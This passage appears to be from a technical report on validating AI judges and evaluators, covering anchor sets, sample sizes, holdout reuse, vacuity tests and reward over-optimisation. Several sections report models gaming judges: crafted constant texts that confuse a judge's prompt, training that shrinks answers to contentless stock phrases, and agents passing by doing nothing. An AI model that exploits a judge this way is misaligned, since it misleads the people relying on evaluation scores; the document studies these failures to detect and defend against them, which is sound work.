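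Results are best reported separately for each kind of anchor, because a single average depends on the mix of anchors, and a developer could raise it just by adding easy cases.

### Labels and secrecy

A program should supply the label whenever it can establish the right verdict. Quinn and colleagues, for example, label customer-service transcripts by checking whether the database ended up in the correct state. Other anchors need experts, who should grade independently against a written standard, without knowing which system wrote the answer or how any judge graded it. If experts started from a judge's verdict, the judge's errors would carry over into the labels.

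The developer should keep every expert's verdict and reasons, not just the final label. (Rhead and colleagues found that exam boards keep no formal record of who set each definitive mark.) If two underwriters accept an answer and another rejects it, the insurer can record the split and put the answer in a separate group. Split cases are unsuitable for measuring error rates because a judge that disagrees with the majority hasn't clearly made a mistake. They can still show when a judge that used to accept half of them begins to accept nearly all.

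Wrong labels make every judge look worse. If a fraction a of the anchors labelled good are really bad, and a fraction b of those labelled bad are really good, then

measured discrimination = (1 − a − b) × true discrimination,

as long as the label errors have nothing to do with the judge's errors. With 10% wrong labels on each side, a perfect judge would show a discrimination of 0.8. If the experts and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the measured value can instead be too high.

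"Bad" labels need the most care when bad outputs are rare. In the essay example, half of the essays that the scorers failed were good. If the insurer's experts made errors at that rate, half of its bad anchors would be mislabelled. Requiring two independent rejections would reduce that share to about 10%.

tianpan.co advises against ever regrading anchors in light of a judge's new scores. Some labels will turn out to be wrong all the same. One way to correct them fairly is to have experts review a random sample of anchors, including those on which the judge agreed with the label, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer then issues a new version of the set and recalculates earlier results on it. If the experts reviewed only the disagreements, every correction would move the labels toward the judge.

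The judge has to read the anchors to grade them, but it never needs the labels. People who write its prompt or choose its training data shouldn't see the anchors, the labels, close paraphrases of the anchors, or other answers to the same questions. An outside supplier that trains on its customers' requests could also train on the anchors, so the developer has to check the contract. Public benchmarks are a poor source of anchors because their material may already be in the model's training data. To check for a leak, the developer can write new anchors of the same kind and difficulty. If the judge does much better on the old ones, it has probably seen them before.

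### How many anchors

Ten labelled examples, the number to which Zhang and colleagues tied their evolving metric, can reveal only gross faults. On five good and five bad anchors, a judge that flips a coin gets at least eight right with probability

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%.

A judge that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting all ten anchors right, so a perfect score doesn't show that a judge is excellent. A judge that is only guessing could also score eight, though that is unlikely.

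False accepts are usually the more worrying error, and only the bad anchors provide evidence about them. A judge with a true false-positive rate of p accepts none of n bad anchors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. This approximation is too high for very small n but close enough from about n = 30 on. The bounds in the table are exact.

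| Bad anchors, none of them accepted | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | almost 0 |

Changes are harder to detect than gross faults. Suppose a judge's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 15%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If each reading uses different bad anchors, the developer needs about 140 per reading. (A developer who repeats such a test every week will probably get a false alarm within a year, unless a sequential test allows for the repetition.)

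Using the same anchors in both readings can reduce the number needed to about 80. The comparison then depends only on anchors whose verdict changed, as in the coin-toss test from the previous section. If the judge still accepts every anchor it accepted before and now also accepts another 10% of the set, six such changes are enough for significance, and 78 anchors give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. More anchors are needed if verdicts change in both directions. If 12% switch from reject to accept and 2% switch from accept to reject, the number is closer to 110. If the two readings of the same anchors are unrelated, it is about 140 again.

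If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, a single changed verdict on an anchor proves that something in the judge has changed. One anchor can't show whether the judge's error rate on other material has risen. If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, the developer should first run it on each anchor several times to learn how many verdicts to expect to change when the judge itself hasn't.

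Related anchors also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the insurer writes five variants of each of 20 questions, and the judge's errors on variants of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 anchors provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, since 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33.

The judge that Quinn and colleagues tuned wrongly passed 11.5% of cases in a small test set, compared with 17.3% for a generic judge. The whole difference came from three transcripts, which are too few to rule out luck even though all three favoured the tuned judge. A test comparing the two judges' overall agreement with the labels gave a p-value of 0.248.

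### How repeated use wears a set out

Measuring a judge on the anchors does harm only when someone uses the result to decide what to keep or try next, because that choice will partly reflect the peculiarities of those anchors. For example, a developer might have 100 anchors, half good and half bad, and learn only the total score of each judge he submits. He submits 100 judges that flip a coin for every anchor, and reverses all the verdicts of any judge that scores below 50. Each judge is then right on about 54% of these anchors, and their majority vote is right on about 79%. On new outputs, the majority vote is still right only about half the time.

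Blum and Hardt (2015) described this kind of attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards and proposed a defence called the *Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If an attacker submits 100 coin-flipping judges, only about five should set a new record even without a margin. The attacker therefore sees no new score for nearly all of them and learns very little about which verdicts to reverse.

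Each time a developer asks how well a judge does, the *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues (2015) compares the judge's results on the tuning examples and on the protected set. If they are close, it returns the tuning result, which the developer could have worked out alone. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the protected result with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. A judge with 88% on the tuning examples and 86% on the protected set would get the answer 88%, while one with 95% and 84% would get an answer near 84%. Noise is also added to the threshold so that the developer can't tell exactly where it is. The developer can ask a great many questions because mainly those that expose overfitting count toward the limit.

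REUSE, the promotion rule of Sun and colleagues, reveals only its decisions. Any given sequence of decisions therefore leads to the same next candidates whatever the evaluation set contains, so an ordinary test of those candidates is valid. But the permitted error has to cover every sequence that could have happened. If three candidates were promoted before round 20, with eight candidates per round, the promotions could have fallen in 969 combinations of rounds and gone to 512 combinations of candidates, which makes almost 500,000 sequences.

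This protection is hard to use with a small anchor set. With an overall limit of 5%, each candidate in that round gets a share of about 1.5 in a trillion. To pass, a new judge would have to be right on at least 40 examples that the current judge gets wrong, and wrong on none that the current judge gets right. If the developer uses other data to pick one candidate per round, the requirement falls to 28. A set of 100 anchors is unlikely to provide even 28 such examples. The smaller of the two evaluation sets that Sun and colleagues used had 2,000 examples.

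All three methods protect a gating set that developers consult repeatedly. Locked anchors follow a simpler rule, which is that nobody may use their results to choose anything. That rule is hard to keep once a judge fails an audit and its developer revises it, because even a bare "failed" influences the next version. After k such yes-or-no answers, the next judge could be any of 2ᵏ judges, and a cautious auditor has to allow for all of them. With 1,000 anchors, a standard worst-case bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for a judge chosen without any such answers and 7.3 points for one chosen after ten. If the auditor instead publishes the list of anchors the judge failed, the set can no longer serve as an independent check after one round.

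Reuse has harmed real leaderboards less than the worst case suggests, as Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues note. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and the newest models did not lose more than the others. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost more, so the new images were probably harder. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little substantial overfitting in 120 competitions on the Kaggle platform. In the runs by Sun and colleagues, the simple promotion rule overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points with 2,000 examples, despite its many mistaken promotions.

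These results concern large test sets and, for ImageNet and Kaggle, people who submit a limited number of sensible models. They give little reassurance when a program tries thousands of judge prompts on 50 anchors. The inflation of 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang measured with 16 questions is a better guide to that case.

### Retiring and replacing anchors

An anchor should be removed when it has leaked, when someone has used its result to make a choice, or when the task has changed so that its label no longer applies. For example, if the insurer rewrites its policies, an answer that was correct last year may now be wrong. These grounds are best written down in advance, because people will always be tempted to remove anchors that the current judge fails. Anchors that every judge gets right are still worth keeping, because a judge could later accept a clear failure that all judges have rejected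 for two years.

Replacing the whole set at once breaks the continuity of the record. When the US survey moved its writing test to computers in 2011, NCES could give no figures for how consistently scorers graded across years. A developer can avoid this by replacing part of the set at a time and running the same judge on the outgoing and incoming anchors. Suppose that on the same day the judge wrongly accepts 8% of the bad anchors in the old batch and 14% in the new one. Apart from chance, the 6-point difference reflects harder anchors, so the developer should compare later readings on the new batch with 14%. Retired anchors can become tuning examples but can't return to the locked set.

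When the judge changes, both the old and new versions should grade all the anchors. Testing companies do something similar when their raters change. As the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains, they use the gap between the two groups' average scores to decide how much to adjust the later scores. This makes the scores comparable, regardless of which group was more accurate. Trusted labels on the anchors can also show which judge is more accurate.

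### Correcting an average with a few labels

A small labelled sample can also correct a judge's average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge grades a large number of outputs, experts label a random sample of them, and

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + average of (expert label − judge's verdict) on the sample.

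Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers from the assistant. Experts check a random sample of 200 of those 10,000 and accept 120 (60%). The judge accepted 142 of the same 200 (71%), so it was 11 points too generous on the sample. Subtracting 11 points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 59%.

This method gives a smaller margin of error than using the experts' 60% directly. In the sample, the judge accepted 28 answers that the experts rejected and rejected 6 that the experts accepted. With these numbers, the standard error falls from 3.5 points to about 2.8, which would take about 300 labels using the experts alone. A later version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unreliable, and could make the 200 labels as precise as about 340 used alone.

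The saving in labels depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Even an unlimited number of judged outputs can't multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. For example, if a judge accepts 85% of good answers and 15% of bad ones, and the system is right 85% of the time, each label is worth at most about 1.5 labels used without the judge. Developers of the strongest systems are the most likely to face this limit, because they rarely have a judge that is clearly better than the system.

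The experts' sample must come at random from the outputs whose average the developer wants to know. A locked anchor set with equal numbers of good and bad answers doesn't qualify. It can provide the judge's two error rates, which allow a different correction:

true share of good outputs = (judge's acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / discrimination.

But this works only if the judge makes errors as often on the current outputs as on the anchors, and optimisation against the judge makes that less likely. Labelling a new random sample after each round of training is safer. Either correction fixes only the average and leaves the individual verdicts unchanged, so a system trained on those verdicts would still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

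### Testing a judge without labels

Some tasks have very few labelled examples, or nobody available to supply them. For these tasks, *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes the "No-Data Algorithm", which uses ideas from cryptographic protocols in which one party proves that it knows something by answering unpredictable challenges.

The evaluator labels an item as acceptable or not, and must produce a second item that is supposed to be similar and deserve the same label. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random. One tests whether the parts of the original have counterparts in the new item that give the same results on each criterion of a rubric. The other tests whether the two items as a whole get the same yes-or-no answers from the rubric. An evaluator that passes goes on to the next round, and one that fails loses the game for that item. The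 main measure of trust is the evaluator's success rate, which is the share of items on which it passes every round.

De Wynter proves that an evaluator without the relevant knowledge survives r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, or 1 in 64 for three rounds. The figure depends on how one models cheating. If an evaluator could always prepare an item that passes one of the two checks, its chance of surviving would still halve with each round, reaching 1 in 8 after three.

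In a test on strings of zeros and ones, a simple classifier had a success rate of 100% under the rules it had learned and 5% under unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's o3-mini got 81% and 28%. De Wynter also tried the method on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, using GPT-4.1 as both evaluator and verifier. The success rate was 86–88% with a standard rubric and about 1% with a deliberately unsuitable one. A weaker model with little West Frisian reached about 35% with the standard rubric.

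The method's proofs make two strong assumptions, that labels have only two values and that the rubric's criteria fully determine the correct label. If the insurer's rubric has no criterion for whether the deductible is right, an evaluator can pass every challenge and still approve wrong answers. De Wynter acknowledges this dependence and warns against treating a high success rate as proof that a model is infallible. In the West Frisian test, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on only 72–77% of the items, well below its success rate.

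That test also used labels. Four native speakers had annotated the answers, and de Wynter used known labels to choose the prompts before the trial began. Using one model as both evaluator and verifier is a further problem. De Wynter argues that this isn't circular, because the two roles involve different tasks and prompts. But if the model misunderstands a criterion, it may well do so in both roles, and the challenges would then confirm the mistake. A few dozen answers labelled by native speakers would be more likely to expose it.

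## Tests with empty, trivial and deliberately damaged answers

Anchor sets are slow to build because experts have to label them, but developers can recognize some bad answers without an expert. An empty answer is wrong for almost any question, so a developer can find out in an afternoon whether an evaluator accepts it. Engineers have long used similar tests on chips and software.

### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

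Chip designers use programs called model checkers to prove that a design obeys a rule in every possible sequence of events. Suppose the rule is "every request is eventually granted", but a design fault prevents the chip from ever sending a request. The rule holds because no request goes ungranted, so the model checker reports success, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the granting mechanism works. Logicians call such a rule *vacuously* true. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM, reported in 1997 that about 20% of rules typically held for trivial reasons in the first runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem.

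In *vacuity detection*, the engineer changes part of the rule and runs the check again. Here, the engineer replaces "granted" with something impossible, so that any request would break the rule. If the altered rule still holds, no request ever occurs, so the original result was not evidence that requests are granted. In general, a rule holds vacuously if one of its parts could be replaced by anything without changing the result.

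*Mutation testing* changes the program instead of the rule. A tool plants a small bug, for example by turning "less than" into "at most", and runs the test suite. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the bug. A suite that catches 160 of 200 planted bugs has a mutation score of 80%. The 40 survivors show where tests may be missing, though some are harmless because they don't affect what the program does.

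Both methods change something that should change the verdict. With an AI evaluator, the developer can change the instructions or the answer. Most published tests change the answer, but changing the instructions can also be revealing. For example, deleting one judge's rubric lowered its measured error.

### A procedure for AI evaluators

The developer starts with a few dozen questions, each with an answer known to be good. The evaluator grades that answer and four replacements:

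- an empty answer
- a constant text that is the same for every question
- a good answer to a different question
- the original answer with one known defect

The developer records how often the evaluator accepts each kind of replacement answer and how far each replacement scores below the original. If the evaluator uses a rubric, the developer records both for every criterion.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections has a judge that checks five criteria and accepts an answer that meets at least three. The insurer runs the procedure on 50 questions. The constant text is a polite note thanking the customer for writing, and the planted defect is a wrong deductible. The table shows how many of the 50 answers met each criterion.

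| Criterion | Good answer | Empty | Constant text | Answer to another question | Wrong deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct deductible | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 44 |
| Answers the question | 48 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| Promises nothing the policy excludes | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Is polite | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Has at most 300 words | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Accepted with three criteria** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
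| **Accepted with four criteria** | 50 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 50 |

The judge accepts every answer, even an empty one, when the pass mark is three criteria. An empty answer is short and contains no promises and nothing offensive, so it meets three criteria. It does so trivially, just as a chip that receives no requests satisfies a rule that every request must be granted.

Raising the pass mark to four rejects the empty answers and most of the irrelevant ones, but the judge still accepts every answer with a wrong deductible. The judge marked the first criterion as met 47 times when the deductible was right and 44 times when it was wrong, so it apparently checks little more than whether the answer mentions a deductible. Even if this criterion worked perfectly, 47 of the 50 answers with a wrong deductible would still pass by meeting the other four. The insurer has to fix the criterion and also require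 answers to meet it to pass.

The last three criteria may be fine, but the replacements didn't test them, because none contained a forbidden promise, a rude remark or 400 words. The insurer has to test each criterion with the defect it is meant to catch. A criterion can also detect a fault in one direction and miss the opposite fault. In a test reported in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash recognised 70% of the chatbot answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too wordy.

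The formula that combines the criteria can be vacuous even if every criterion works. In Rao and Callison-Burch's software, a rubric that contains only penalties starts at the full score and subtracts from it, so an empty answer that triggers no penalty gets full marks. The software also lets a judge abstain from a criterion, and one setting leaves those criteria out of the score. Under that setting, an empty answer can also get 100% if the judge abstains on everything except length. Other settings avoid this by counting an abstention as zero or as a failure.

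Two controls make the results easier to interpret. The developer can reword the sentence that contains the deductible to see whether the judge's score changes even when the meaning doesn't. Someone should also confirm that each planted defect makes the answer worse, since deleting a sentence that repeats another does no harm.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a pass. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) requires the correct submission to score higher than every worse one by more than the evaluator's smallest meaningful difference, so a tie is a failure. If nobody can establish which submission is correct, the result is "not probed", which never counts as a pass.

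### Constant texts and contentless answers

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested three popular benchmarks with "models" that returned the same text to every question. One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses GPT-4 as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Constant texts that contained only self-praise or a request for a good grade won fewer than 1% of the comparisons. But a constant text designed to confuse the judge about the structure of its prompt won 76.8% (after the benchmark's adjustment for length), and an automated search raised that to 86.5%. The best verified real model had 57.5%.

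So the judge would have passed an ordinary test with constant text but was easy to manipulate. Keeping the exact wording of its prompt secret may not have helped much. In a separate experiment with a Llama-3 judge, Zheng and colleagues refined the text on reworded versions of the prompt, and the text still won 92% of comparisons under the original prompt.

These win rates are outdated, since they describe a GPT-4 model from November 2023. Later studies found that trivial answers can succeed without any crafted text, both with judges that provide training rewards and in agent benchmarks.

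A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) to discover that their judge accepted empty answers, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and a response from the model being trained, and checked whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock phrases that introduced a solution without giving one, but the judge kept accepting them.

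The researchers then gave various judges ten contentless responses, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock phrases, to about 18,000 questions from five test sets. They also measured how well most of these judges agreed with human labels on 500 ordinary answers.

| Judge | Contentless answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one test set | Kappa with human labels |
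|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B trained as a grader) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B (the same, with extra training on empty openings) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 on ordinary answers, which would look excellent in a normal validation, yet it accepted two thirds of the answers that contained nothing. The ordinary answers were a small model's attempts at the problems, so they were unlikely to reveal this weakness. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may have quite different acceptance rates.

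How often an evaluator accepts contentless answers also depends on the kind of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an average of 0.7% of them on a set of questions from many subjects, but 25.6% on a set of difficult school mathematics problems. An auditor who used only the first set would have found almost nothing wrong.

Some obvious remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference, worked better for mathematics. On grade-school problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, which a judge often can't grade without seeing the question, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

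To train a more resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 labelled answers from earlier work and added 20,000 model answers cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was among them. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted almost no contentless answers and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the 160,000 older answers, which alone brought the average acceptance rate for contentless answers down from 12.6% to 1.1%. The 20,000 new ones mainly removed the remaining bad cases, such as an 11.5% acceptance rate for a blank response to general reasoning questions.

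### Agents that do nothing

An AI agent's work often ends in a changed database or file, which a program can check instead of asking a judge to assess the agent's words. This check can also be vacuous if the correct final state is the same as the starting state.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Its evaluator compares the database after the conversation with the state it should be in. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing always achieves. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed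 35% of the airline tasks.

Checking that the agent refused the request and gave the right reason would distinguish an agent that handled the request well from one that said nothing. Adding a language-model judge doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will make this distinction. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply whenever the expected answer was "N/A".

Test suites for code can have a similar fault. Zhu and colleagues therefore require test inputs that affect the output. Their example is the function relu, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a suite contains only negative inputs, a program that always returns zero passes every test.

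Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist that some benchmarks now use, including *BankerToolBench* (2026), which grades agents on investment-banking work. *BankerToolBench* reports that an agent that does nothing scores 0 because it produces no files to grade. This test is necessary but easy to pass. Submitting a blank spreadsheet with the right file name would be a more demanding test.

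### Planted defects in agents' work

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited ComtradeBench, a benchmark some of them had built, using more demanding submissions. The agents being tested download trade records from an unreliable mock service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned data with a report on how they did it. A program awards up to 100 points for qualities such as correctness, completeness and robustness, but never compares the submitted records with the true ones.

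On one task, the evaluator graded the report instead of the data. An empty data file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of 2,345 invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. Attaching a contradictory report to correct records lowered the score by 0.398 points.

This fault also affected the scores of real agents. When the models had to do all the work themselves on one task, Llama-3.3-70B submitted none of the true records and still averaged 0.523. Four other models submitted perfectly correct data, but their scores ranged from 0.768 to 0.948. The evaluator's scores also appeared to confirm a preregistered hypothesis that steadily rising difficulty harms agents more than constant difficulty of the same average level. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower under rising difficulty, a statistically significant difference, but its data were equally correct in both conditions.

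The benchmark needed a different setup as well as a better evaluator. In its standard setup, a fixed program around the model retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models therefore submitted identical files, and an evaluator that compared the records with the truth gave all seven a perfect score. That evaluator separated the models only when they had to do these steps themselves, and their scores then ranged from 0 to 1.

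Other benchmarks did better. In the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls a software tool correctly, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried five submissions for each of 400 entries. The checker accepted all 400 correct calls and rejected every call with wrong values, invented content, wrong names or missing arguments. They also replayed a successful τ-bench conversation, which passed. When they corrupted either one database entry or the required answer, the conversation failed. But an agent that did nothing passed 5 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks. An evaluator that catches planted defects can therefore still accept empty work on particular tasks, so it makes sense to run every test on every task.

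The wider survey of nine benchmarks classified only ComtradeBench as grading form alone, but five of the nine classifications are based on reading the evaluator's code without running it. Those five include the one benchmark that relies mainly on a language-model judge, because the survey's tests make no model calls.

### Evaluators that reject good answers

An evaluator that rejects everything would pass every test with bad answers, so the procedure also includes good answers, which should vary in wording and method. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes eight valid solutions that the checkers in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, failed to recognise because the agents had used a different method.

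A good answer can also stop passing after the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points. They recommend an automatic solver that carries out a known correct solution for each task. The benchmark's developer can run it regularly to find tasks that have become impossible to pass.

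Low acceptance of empty answers can be misleading for a language-model judge as well. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and the smallest accepted the fewest contentless answers. But its kappa with human labels was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge, whether it rejected most answers or graded almost at random.

### What passing proves

An evaluator that accepts good answers and rejects empty, irrelevant and badly damaged ones can detect large differences, but it may still be unable to tell a good answer from a slightly better one, or a correct solution from a plausible wrong one. Zhou treats trivial text and plausible wrong answers as separate weaknesses. Zhou's model learned to write cleanly structured wrong answers with arithmetic mistakes, so a judge trained to reject empty phrases could easily accept these answers.

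A developer can learn more by making the defects smaller. The insurer might first multiply the deductible by ten, then change it by 10%, and finally leave out a rare exception. If the judge catches 48 of 50 defects of the first kind, 30 of 50 of the second and 6 of 50 of the third, it is a poor choice for ranking answers that differ only in how they handle exceptions.

Even these detection rates are probably too optimistic. If someone changes a deductible from 500 to 700 euros but leaves the rest of the answer alone, the payout will no longer match it, and the judge may notice the contradiction. When the assistant gets the deductible wrong, it will usually calculate the payout from the wrong figure, and the answer will look consistent. To measure how often the judge misses such errors, the insurer still needs examples of the assistant's own mistakes.

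## Experiments that train a system against its judge

Planted defects show which errors a judge misses, but a system trained against that judge may never learn to make them. Testing whether it does requires a training run in which the judge supplies the reward and quality is tracked by a separate measure that isn't used in training.

### Reward over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for such experiments. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model replaced the human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against one of the small ones. The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell, an effect called *reward over-optimisation*.

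One of their methods was best-of-n selection, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's score then followed the curve

score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones (it is the square root of a statistical distance called KL divergence), and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held when they went up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models with more training data gave better results, but a penalty for straying from the original language model had much the same effect as stopping early.

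Ordinary random errors can't explain the fall in true quality. If the small model's score were the true quality plus unrelated noise, selecting harder would still improve true quality, but by less than the score indicated. The fall therefore suggests systematic errors, though Gao and colleagues note that an unusual kind of noise could also cause it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods that skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhou's experiments use one of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

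### An audit with a hidden anchor

The 2022 experiment used another reward model as the "truth". Zhou instead used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the small open model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. After two rounds, the model answered 1,319 test questions, and a program compared its final answers with the known solutions. This comparison is the *hidden anchor*, a locked anchor that the judge never sees.

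The judge's acceptance rate, averaged over three random seeds, rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The original, untrained judge also accepted far more of the wrong answers than before, so the rise was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient during training.

The judge–truth gap depends on three quantities: the system's accuracy, the judge's false-positive rate, and its *false-negative rate*, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts

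accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Subtracting the accuracy leaves

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was about 0.036. The judge therefore overstated accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 percentage points, and training widened that gap by another 23 points.

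Since the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false-negative rate can't fall below 0, it follows that

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy.

The table compares this ceiling, calculated from the accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
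| Qwen3-4B, reasoning written out | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

In the rows marked "reasoning suppressed", the model had to answer in a short fixed format without thinking first. Zhou imposed this restriction to lower the model's accuracy so that a gap could appear.

The bound is true by arithmetic when it uses a system's current accuracy, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The version in the table could fail only if training made the system less accurate. The empirical finding is that the gap came very close to its ceiling when accuracy was low.

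With reasoning written out, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap stayed small because few answers were wrong.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. Zhou's main run doesn't meet that definition, because accuracy stayed flat, but it is still a case of overfitting to the judge.

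Zhou checked that the judge's verdicts were responsible by repeating the training with the same algorithm and data but rewarding correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 1 point. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the acceptance rate in this comparison rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't improve.

### Other judges and panels of judges

The model might have learned to exploit a quirk of its own judge that another judge would catch. To check this, Zhou had judges not used in training evaluate the model's answers from before and after training.

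| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge, including those from other companies, accepted more wrong answers than before, so λ, the share of the bias that a grader has in common with the development judge, was above 0. The Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose the least, but its true-positive rate also fell, from 75% to 65%. That fall accounts for about half of its loss of discrimination.

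The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only if all three judges do. The figures come from the run in which the panel did best after training. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

Zhou gives a mathematical argument for why panels fail. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, a unanimous panel would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the wrong answers. But all three judges tend to accept the same plausible ones, so the panel accepts

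0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

If training then makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, the panel's rate rises to 66%. A majority vote would do worse, with its rate rising from 50% to 88%. Zhou proves that no *monotone* rule becomes less likely to accept wrong answers as they become more plausible. A monotone rule is one that never turns an acceptance into a rejection because another judge has also accepted.

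The proof assumes that all the judges respond to a single quality, plausibility, and that their remaining errors are independent. It doesn't apply if any judge on the panel checks something else, for example by running the code or working out the answer.

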